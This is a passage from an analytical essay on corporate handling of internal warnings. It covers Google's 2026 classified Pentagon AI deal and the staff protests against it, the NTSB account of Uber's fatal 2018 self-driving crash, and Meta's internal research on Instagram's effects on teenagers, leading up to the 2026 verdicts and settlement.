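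A few months later Alphabet, Google's parent company, asked shareholders to vote against an independent audit of military and surveillance uses of its products. Its board cited the AI Principles, which no longer contained the two exclusions, as a reason no further oversight was necessary.

### The classified deal of April 2026

Google had been rebuilding its defence business for some years. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, and in December 2025 its Gemini models began powering a chatbot for all defence personnel. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use". The AI laboratory Anthropic refused to drop its exclusions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

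Turner spent those months trying to keep Google from agreeing to the same terms. He collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and a review body. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, and Turner says he never got an assessment from them. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google wouldn't sign. This is Turner's account. He left in protest, and the managers may remember events differently, but Google did sign, as he had feared.

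On Monday 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military AI work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents. They argued in part that because classified networks are air-gapped, or cut off from the public internet, Google would not see what the military asked its models or what it did with the answers. Only rejecting all classified work, they wrote in the letter, quoted in The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, could guarantee that Google played no part in harmful uses. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), so it had almost certainly decided before the letter arrived.

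Under the agreement, the military "should not" use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Fortune that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, read the contract as requiring Google to remove safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

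Google publicly defended itself by saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). On 1 May the department named eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

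*Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reported that by August several employees had said publicly that they had resigned over the deal. In October Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, left over the company's American and Israeli military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned the same month, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses and little knowledge of them, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's interviews. BSR had raised much the same problem about Nimbus five years earlier. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts through a consistent process and forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns.

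### The case for the work, and the reply

An elected government has a better claim than a technology company to decide how a country defends itself. The Pentagon made this argument against Anthropic, saying that suppliers should not dictate how the military uses their products in wartime. Better analysis of drone video could also reduce civilian casualties, as Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi (2018) noted in *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google*. They expected the Pentagon to continue with AI if Google withdrew, and it did. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over Maven.

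These are good reasons to sell to armed forces, but weaker reasons to do so without enforceable conditions. Turner accepts, for the sake of argument, that democracies need military AI, but argues that Google could still supply some uses and refuse others. A company that claims to weigh benefits against harms has to know roughly what its customer is doing. This weakens the good-purpose argument for both contracts, because Google gave up most of its means of finding out.

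Limiting the customer to lawful uses still lets American agencies buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which legal experts told Fortune amounts in practice to mass surveillance. Elections also don't give everyone affected a say. The warning about Nimbus concerned Palestinians in the West Bank, who cannot vote in Israel's national elections.

The critics' demand for full visibility amounts to a demand that Google refuse the work, because no military will let a supplier watch its secret operations. The April letter's signatories accepted this and asked Google to refuse. Turner sought a compromise, with audits designed to respect classification, but Google never tried it.

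### Why the objections worked in 2018

The size of the contracts doesn't explain the difference. Google expected Maven to bring in $250 million a year, while the $1.26 billion forecast for Nimbus comes to about $180 million a year. (A broader estimate, which included sales to Israeli banks and companies, was much higher.)

Timing better explains why Google left Maven but went ahead with the later contracts. Maven had an end date, so Google could leave by letting the contract expire. The advisers on Nimbus warned Google in confidence, and by the time other employees could protest, it had signed a contract it could hardly get out of. In 2026, Google didn't announce the classified deal to its staff, according to Turner, who learned of it from a messaging group.

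Employees had also lost much of their bargaining power. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs across the industry had made organizing harder. The 2018 letter drew about 4,000 signatures, compared with about 1,000 for the 2026 letter. The engineers in 2018 had also withheld work that Google needed. Turner hoped Dean would apply similar pressure, because he thought Dean's departure would badly hurt Gemini. Dean left in August to found a start-up, but there is no public sign that he had threatened to leave over the deal.

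Refusing the Pentagon had become riskier. In 2018, Google could drop a contract and satisfy its critics. Later that year, its staff also fought a plan for a censored search engine in China. In 2026, the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing, and so many rivals had agreed that Google was unlikely to be the only company blamed.

All these changes had effects in the same direction, so three contracts are not enough to show which mattered most. The contracts are consistent with Greene's 2018 explanation that Google left Maven because staying had become too damaging. But damage to the company may not be the only reason Google withdraws. The Next Web reported that Google also pulled out of a Pentagon drone-swarm project in 2026, and Turner, by then a critic of management, took this as a sign that the company's ethics review can sometimes stop a contract.

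According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026, because it had walked away after the 2018 protest and might do so again.

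## Uber's self-driving tests before the fatal crash of 2018

A manager at the ride-hailing company Uber warned about the company's own self-driving test cars five days before one of them killed a woman in 2018. Google's advisers on Nimbus, by contrast, warned about what a customer might do with Google's software in the years ahead.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo that Uber had fitted with self-driving equipment hit her at 39 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, a test operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. Herzberg was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car.

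The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and describes how Uber ran its tests. It doesn't mention the manager's email, which The Information, a technology news site, had published in December 2018, so each account can be used as a partial check on the other.

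### Miller's email

Robbie Miller was a manager in testing operations at Uber's self-driving unit. On 13 March he sent an 890-word email to Eric Meyhofer, who ran the unit, Jon Thomason, its vice president for software, and five other executives and lawyers. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology.

Miller, a manager at Uber, wrote that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Smart Cities Dive reported that, by his figures, the cars hit something every 15,000 miles and operators had to take control every one to three miles. Miller also complained that Uber was slow to investigate incidents, including one in which a car drove along the pavement. He wrote that some operators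 lacked proper training and some kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. He wanted Uber to put a second person back in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

Five days after Miller's internal warning to Meyhofer and others, Uber was still testing with one operator per car. In their defence, five days is not long to check so many complaints, and Gizmodo reported that Miller was about to leave for another job. But he had already reported a near-crash the previous November, according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018). Uber was also able to stop testing quickly, as it did in every city the day after Herzberg died.

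Some of Miller's claims are hard to reconcile with what Uber told investigators. The company's records listed 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. The Uber car hit a bent bollard in one and a parked car in another, and passers-by vandalized it in the other two. Miller may have been counting damage that happened while people were driving, which this list leaves out. A car that brakes unnecessarily is also more likely to be hit from behind, so the software may still have been partly at fault in the 25 rear-end crashes. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) says that The Information checked Miller's claims with current and former employees, but a dozen or so damaged cars in one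 month is far more than the two incidents a month in Uber's records.

The NTSB more clearly supports his complaint about discipline. Under Uber's rules, using a phone while operating a car meant dismissal. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine.

### How the software lost track of Herzberg

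Uber's software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then predicted where the object would go. The prediction depended on the usual goal of that class, such as following a lane, and on the object's previous positions.

Two features of this design mattered in Tempe. The software discarded an object's previous positions whenever the object's classification changed. It also didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still predict from a person's movement that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

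| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
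| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The sensors first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, so the car had room to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it lost the evidence that she was moving sideways.

Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalk. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Operators had also trained on a closed course with motorized dummies simulating pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Uber had therefore prepared its operators for a hazard that it had not programmed its software to account for. That can be acceptable in an unfinished system, but only if the operators are reliable.

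### The brakes

Uber designed its software not to brake hard for one second after detecting an emergency. Uber called this "action suppression" and said it was worried that false alarms could make a car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car did not alert them when the second began.

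If the danger remained after the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and Vasquez began to steer away 0.02 seconds before impact.

Removing the delay alone might not have saved Herzberg. Uber had limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, and the software recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Weaker braking would still have slowed the car, but Uber had ruled out emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe.

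The Volvo came with a factory-installed system for detecting pedestrians and braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with the system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, drove a standard Volvo at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

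Uber and Volvo told investigators that Uber's self-driving system and Volvo's own system were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way of choosing between conflicting commands. Streetsblog reported that Uber officials gave incompatibility "at the time" as the reason for disabling Volvo's system. By the time Uber resumed road tests nine months after the crash, it had solved both problems by moving its own radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority. Uber had chosen to test on public roads before the crash without making these changes.

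### One operator instead of two

These choices left the operator as the main protection against a crash. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In September and October it gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that made recording simpler. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more cars. It had 40 cars and 254 operators in Tempe, so it could have kept two people in each car by running fewer cars at a time. Its rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, used two operators per car, according to Fortune (2019).

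People are very poor at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails, and tend to get worse as the machine improves, which researchers call automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. On her last trip, she was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap that night, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same road where the car later hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

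A colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed the television show. Uber also filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager, so one person was responsible for both running the tests and judging their risks. This may explain how Uber came to rely on the operator to make up for the limits of the software and brakes while making the operator's job harder. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought the company had itself become complacent and dropped the second person because the tests were going so well. His explanation resembles the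 normalization of deviance, though Miller's email suggests that not everyone at Uber thought the tests were going well.

### Why Uber was in a hurry

Uber gave investigators mostly technical reasons: false alarms, radar interference and a simpler tablet. These reasons are weaker evidence because Uber gave them only after the crash, although Volvo confirmed the interference problem. Only one reason, the wish to run more cars, concerned the pace of testing.

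Another possible explanation for how many people Uber put in each test car is competition with Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google. This is an inference, and it doesn't appear in the NTSB's report. Waymo was certainly ahead in one respect, since by January 2019 it held California's only permit to test cars with nobody inside. Waymo's lead gave Uber a motive to collect test miles quickly, but there is no proof in this that the motive determined how many people sat in each car.

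The other explanation is that engineers suppressed sudden braking to make rides smoother for demonstrations to senior management. But engineers worried only about false alarms could have chosen the same design, so their motive can't be inferred from the design.

Saving lives is a well-documented reason for developing self-driving cars. In 2018, 36,560 people died on American highways, and the NTSB told the Senate that most of these deaths could be linked directly to human error. If automation could prevent even a tenth of the annual toll, each year of delay would mean more than 3,600 preventable deaths. That is a serious argument for testing quickly, even on public roads, where an unfinished system will make mistakes.

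The lives that self-driving cars might eventually save are a poor argument for testing with one operator, because the main cost of a second is another person's wages. The crash also delayed development more than a cautious programme might have, since Uber stopped self-driving tests on public roads for nine months. The investigators' account gives no sign that Uber considered those lives when it removed the second operator or disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

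### Who answered for the crash, and what changed

Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation (Hawkins, *Uber driver in first-ever deadly self-driving crash pleads guilty*). No executive who received Miller's email faced charges.

The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal blame, named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine. Vasquez had broken a rule she knew, so there was a case for charging her. But it was Uber that had decided operators should work alone and had disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency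 braking.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but the state made no broader change to its rules. In November 2019, other companies could still test there as Uber had. Pennsylvania, by contrast, issued new guidance, which officials told investigators the crash had strongly influenced. Under it, a company testing above 25 mph needed either a second operator or extra training for a single one.

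Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor. The software now allowed for jaywalking and kept an object's previous positions when reclassifying it. Uber had removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though only at the lower speed. It had also created a separate safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing.

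Uber simulated the crash using software from September 2018, only six months after Herzberg's death. In the simulation, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. Although Uber ran the simulation itself, the result suggests that the company could have fixed the fault before the crash if it had required this before testing on that road.

In 2020 another manager emailed a 1,500-word warning directly to Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. The manager wrote that the unit had made so little progress that someone had to speak up "before a disaster befalls us". Efrati reported in The Information that after five years and about $2.5 billion, Uber's car couldn't drive more than half a mile without a problem. That December Uber agreed to hand the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and to invest $400 million in the company. The deal left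 Uber with about a quarter of Aurora.

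## Instagram, teenagers and Meta's internal research

In June 2016, Andrew Bosworth, then a Facebook vice president, posted a memo called "The Ugly" on an internal forum. He wrote that connecting people could do harm: "Maybe it costs a life by exposing someone to bullies." He added that terrorists might use Facebook to coordinate an attack. He still called anything that connected more people "de facto good", and argued that this justified everything the company did to grow, including its "questionable contact importing practices", or ways of collecting users' address books. Bosworth later became chief technology officer and defended face recognition on Meta's glasses.

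BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018. Bosworth replied that he didn't agree with it and hadn't when he wrote it, but had wanted to start a discussion. Mark Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it, and that the company had never believed the ends justify the means.

Both men may have been telling the truth, so the company's targets are better evidence of its priorities. In December 2015 Zuckerberg told staff to raise the time people spent on Instagram by 10% within five years, according to a complaint by Tennessee, one of many states that sued Meta (Facebook's name since 2021). A plan for 2017 put "grow teen time spent" first among the year's main goals. Such targets are ordinary in business and don't show that anyone accepted deaths for the sake of growth, but they gave managers a reason to resist any finding that teenagers should use Instagram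 less.

Tennessee also says Zuckerberg misled the public in October 2019 by saying Meta did not let its teams set goals for time spent. The evidence for this is weaker, because the targets the state quotes date from two to four years before his statement and Meta could have dropped them by then.

### What Instagram's researchers asked teenagers

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series of articles based on documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. The documents included several studies of teenagers on Instagram. For one project in 2019, researchers spoke to 40 teenagers in depth and surveyed about 2,500 in the United States and Britain. On a slide from that year they wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Slides from March 2020 stated more carefully that 32% of teenage girls said that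 when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

The Journal reported that top executives had reviewed the research and that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it. The research was therefore an internal warning, though less definite than Robbie Miller's email about Uber's cars.

Facebook objected that the Journal had misread the slides. It said the one-in-three figure covered only girls who had told the researchers they had problems with body image, not all teenage girls. Even in that group, most said Instagram made things better or made no difference. On the other 11 issues in the survey, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness, more of the girls who struggled with an issue said Instagram helped than said it hurt. In the same files, 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Facebook put this at about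 1% of everyone surveyed.

Facebook was right about the denominators, and its own researchers had written the misleading slide. But even 1% of teenagers on a service as big as Instagram would be a very large number of people.

The teenagers' answers are weak evidence of cause. The researchers asked them what Instagram did to them, and people are often wrong about why they feel bad. A girl who is already unhappy may spend more time on Instagram, or blame it because she has heard others blame it. The favourable answers have the same weakness, so Facebook could not consistently dismiss the girls who said Instagram hurt them and rely on the ones who said it helped. Zuckerberg had already drawn on favourable research in March 2021, when he told Congress that using social apps to connect with people can benefit mental health.

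In June 2021, Meta's researchers also found that about 70% of teenage girls saw "too much" sensitive content, meaning content that often made them feel worse about themselves. They linked roughly one in five of the posts girls saw to them comparing their own looks more negatively with other people's. These findings are better evidence about the product than answers to a question about mood, because Meta chooses which posts to recommend. But they don't separate the effect of the posts from the tendency of girls who worry about their looks to follow accounts about looks.

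### Two ways to count the same harm

Every quarter Meta published the share of views on Instagram that went to posts breaking its rules. In 2021 it also asked users what they had come across in the previous seven days. The State of Tennessee set the results side by side:

| | Share of views, third quarter of 2021 | Users who had seen it in a week | Users aged 13 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm content | Under 0.05% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
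| Bullying | 0.05% to 0.06% | 28.3% | 27.2% |

In the same survey, 13.0% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted advances in the previous week, and 10.8% said someone had bullied them.

The two sets of figures can both be true. If one view in 2,000 shows self-harm content, and that content is spread evenly (which it almost certainly isn't), a person who looks at 140 posts in a week has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^140, or about 7%, of seeing at least one such post. Users may also count posts that don't break Meta's rules. Meta's published number was useful for judging how well its moderators were doing, but a parent deciding whether to let a child use Instagram would have learned far more from the survey.

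Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a contractor, made this case in an email to Zuckerberg and three other executives on 5 October 2021. He wrote that there was a "critical gap" in how the company approached harm, and proposed that it judge itself by what users experienced. Zuckerberg didn't reply, according to Tennessee, and Meta went on publicizing the quarterly figures. An internal audit in March 2021 had recommended citing the quarterly reports to counter the belief that Meta allowed harmful content to spread.

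Meta's handling of a tool that showed people how long they had spent on Instagram is harder to defend. By March 2020 employees knew its numbers were wrong. "We're sharing bad metrics externally," one wrote, adding that this created legal liability every day it continued. The team responsible for retiring features recommended removing the tool. Instagram's head of policy objected that the tool was the company's "biggest proof point" on addiction, and that Meta would lose credibility with mental health groups if it removed it without a replacement. An employee who had wanted to remove the tool then concluded that the regulatory and brand risk of doing so outweighed the gain in users' trust.

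In messages written before the decision, the employees weighed a known fault against the company's reputation, as the amoral calculator model predicts. Tennessee chose these messages to win a case, and others may show staff trying to repair the tool. The policy head had a fair point that parents would have been left with nothing, but Meta could have told users that the numbers were unreliable.

### The study in which people quit

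Researchers can test whether a product makes people unhappy by having some users stop using it and comparing them with similar users who continue. If the users who stop are chosen at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of stopping.

In 2020, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happens when people stop using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta then ended the project. It became public in November 2025, when Reuters reported on a court filing by school districts suing the company. According to the filing, Meta told staff that media coverage of the company had tainted the results, while a researcher wrote privately that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. The filing also says another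 employee compared keeping quiet about the results to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Andy Stone, Meta's head of communications, responded that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. He said that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit, and that this showed nothing about the effect of using it.

His objection has some merit. A study of quitting Facebook can't use a placebo, because participants know they have quit, so those who expect to feel better may report that they do. The study also covered Facebook, not Instagram, and lasted only a week. These limitations are reasons to run a better study, but they don't explain why Meta kept the result to itself.

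Meta did help with a much larger experiment the same autumn, which Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues reported in 2025 in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They paid about 35,000 adults to stop using one of the two services before the 2020 American election, some for six weeks and the rest, for comparison, for one week. Leaving Instagram for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.04 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Women under 25 accounted for most of that improvement.

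An effect this small makes it hard to believe that Instagram severely harms its average adult user, though a few people could still be seriously harmed. The experiment included nobody under 18. The fact that it was run is evidence against the simplest version of the charge against Meta, that it would not let anyone test whether Instagram causes harm.

### The filters that imitated cosmetic surgery

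Some Instagram camera filters imitate the effects of cosmetic surgery, such as a thinner nose or fuller lips. Meta temporarily disabled these filters in late 2019 after public criticism, and its staff had to decide whether to make the ban permanent.

That November, Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice president for product design, emailed other executives proposing that Meta "disallow effects that mimic plastic surgery". According to a Massachusetts complaint described by Silicon Republic, everyone who replied supported the proposal until one executive said Zuckerberg had questioned whether the filters "represent real harm".

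The evidence for the ban was mostly expert opinion. According to the Washington State Attorney General, Meta had consulted 21 independent experts around the world, who found that the filters could have "severe impacts" on users and on people who saw the pictures. Lawyers at a later trial said there were 18 experts. Instagram's head of policy appealed directly to Zuckerberg. "We're talking about actively encouraging young girls into body dysmorphia," she wrote in an email quoted by Good Morning America. Body dysmorphia is a disorder in which people can't stop thinking about flaws in their appearance that others barely notice.

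Staff had arranged to discuss the ban with Zuckerberg on 2 April 2020. The day before, the meeting was taken off the calendar and he vetoed the proposal. He wrote that there was a "clear demand" for the filters and that he had seen "no data" suggesting they were harmful. He also thought a ban would be paternalistic. Stewart replied that she would support his decision, but said for the record that she didn't think it was "the right call given the risks".

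Massachusetts calls Zuckerberg's remark about data false. Whether it was false depends on what he meant by data and on whether he had read what his staff prepared for him. The experts' findings were evidence, but they were opinions about what filters can do, not measurements of what these filters had done to Instagram's users. If he meant measurements, he may have been right that there were none.

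Meta could have produced one. Technology firms routinely withhold a feature from a random group of users and compare them with everyone else, and the company could have kept the filters switched off while it did this. There is no public sign that it ran such a test. Instead, Zuckerberg required the people who wanted a ban to prove harm, while he accepted popularity as sufficient reason to bring the filters back. Demand shows that people want a filter and says nothing about whether it hurts them. (How much proof of harm a firm can reasonably ask for is a general question that goes well beyond filters.)

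The record shows that he gave his reason at the time and has kept to it. At a trial in February 2026, he again said that removing the filters completely would have been too "paternalistic", as Fortune (2026) reported. That is a serious argument about adults, who may wear make-up or pay a surgeon, but it is much weaker for 13-year-olds, whom Instagram already treats differently in other ways. Banning the filters only for users under 18 would have met most of his objection.

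Meta compromised by letting outsiders offer the filters but not making any itself. This was an odd policy for a company that saw no evidence of harm, and it did little to protect girls on Instagram, who could still find the same filters. Six months after the veto, Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, listed "face and body altering filters" in an internal report among features that linked Instagram to the objectification of women.

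*Mark Zuckerberg opposed banning plastic surgery filters* (Aarons and Mekelburg, 2023) reports that when the dispute became public, a Meta spokesperson said that every major platform and phone camera has filters, and that Meta bans those that directly promote cosmetic surgery. A filter can imitate surgery without promoting it, so this did not resolve the point Stewart had raised. In January 2025, Meta closed the platform on which outsiders built filters, saying it wanted to put resources into other products. The closure removed most of the disputed filters, five years after Meta had rejected safety arguments for removing them.

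### Two verdicts in March 2026

Juries in two states found against Meta within two days. On 24 March a jury in New Mexico decided that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children, and set civil penalties of $375 million. That case was largely about adults who used Facebook and Instagram to exploit children sexually. The state did not have to prove that Instagram causes depression.

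The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies had caused harm to one person. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child, and that beauty filters had contributed to her body dysmorphia. On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent and held Meta 70% responsible. Meta's share of the damages was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

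Meta disagreed with both verdicts and argued that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health. Under California law, however, the Los Angeles jury only had to find that the companies' negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in this woman's harm, not its only cause. The verdict therefore doesn't settle how often Instagram harms teenagers, which Meta's own researchers had been trying to find out.

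The Los Angeles damages were trivial for Meta, but thousands of similar claims were pending. In May the company settled with a school district in eastern Kentucky, a few weeks before a trial that would have been a test case for about 1,200 districts, according to The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026).

### The August settlement

A larger trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Twenty-nine states were suing Meta in federal court over features that they said addicted children and over its collection of data from children under 13. Four states' claims went to trial first. Béjar testified that Meta had consistently put profit before safety. Other witnesses said that Meta's safety tools for teenagers were "designed to fail". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted promoting new tools without disclosing that few people had used them in early tests, according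 to Cutler (2026), in *Meta Platforms to pay up to USD18 billion*.

On 26 August, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta and the states announced a settlement covering 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) ranks it as the largest state consumer protection settlement except for the tobacco settlements of the 1990s. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal with the 29 states the same day.

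Several terms depend on whether YouTube and TikTok accept similar ones:

| | At first | If YouTube and TikTok join |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's payment over ten years | At least $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |
| Default daily limit for under-18s | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook together | One hour on each app |
| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Length of commitment to the limit and the block | Five years | Ten years |

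The last $5 billion is released only if the two rivals also make matching payments. Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion, probably because its list of participants includes Texas, unlike the states' list.

The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) calls the time limit a "hard cap", but a parent can lift it, and it doesn't apply to direct messages. The stricter version would still allow two hours a day for a teenager who divides the time equally between Instagram and Facebook.

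Meta also agreed to mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts from teenagers and let them choose a feed that its recommendation systems don't personalize. Hiding likes may achieve little. Instagram's researchers told Zuckerberg in 2020 that they had tested this and seen no change in overall measures of well-being. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years.

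The settlement bans cosmetic-surgery filters for users under 18, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta says it already blocked teenagers from using these filters and will now also block "extreme makeup filters". By its own account, then, Meta had already adopted a version of the ban that Zuckerberg vetoed in 2020, but only for teenagers.

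Meta did not admit wrongdoing. It presented the agreement as a continuation of its "longstanding efforts" to support teenagers and called on its rivals to follow. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, told reporters that Meta had "essentially surrendered at trial", according to MLex (2026). Both sides had reasons to exaggerate. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts thought unlikely if not impossible. Even a small chance of a ruinous judgment gives an innocent company a good reason to settle. The guaranteed payment averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

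The agreement leaves thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts in place, as EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) points out. The agreement also ended the trial before a jury could decide whether Meta had deceived the public about its researchers' findings.

### Research after the leaks

Meta began cutting back its work on teenagers' mental health before Haugen's documents came out. In July 2020, marketing and communications staff mentioned that the company had "just deprioritized the mental health team". In November 2021, two months after the first articles, Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs, repeated a request for more people to work on users' well-being. Susan Li, a finance executive, answered that staffing was too "constrained", according to Silicon Republic's account of the Massachusetts complaint.

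The leaks gave Meta another reason to restrict research, because any slide might now end up in a newspaper or in court. The State of Tennessee alleges that the company limited which employees could see such findings to prevent leaks. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported on documents, mostly about virtual reality, that current and former employees had given to Congress. Within weeks of Haugen's disclosures, Meta had written new rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children. Researchers could bring in lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would keep the work confidential, or they could describe their findings less precisely and avoid words such as "illegal".

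Jason Sattizahn, one of the researchers, gave a more serious example. He said that during an interview in Germany, a teenage boy told him that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager then ordered the recording deleted. Meta replied that its critics had combined a few examples to fit a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being, in its virtual-reality division since 2022.

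The number of studies is good evidence against the claim that Meta stopped doing research, but it doesn't address the complaint that lawyers influenced what researchers could write down. Some of the lawyers' advice has an innocent explanation, since a researcher with no legal training who calls a product "illegal" may be wrong, and a plaintiff will quote the word anyway. NASA's engineers had a similar problem when outsiders read "catastrophe" on their charts. But if Sattizahn's account of a deleted child safety interview is right, no concern about wording could excuse the deletion.

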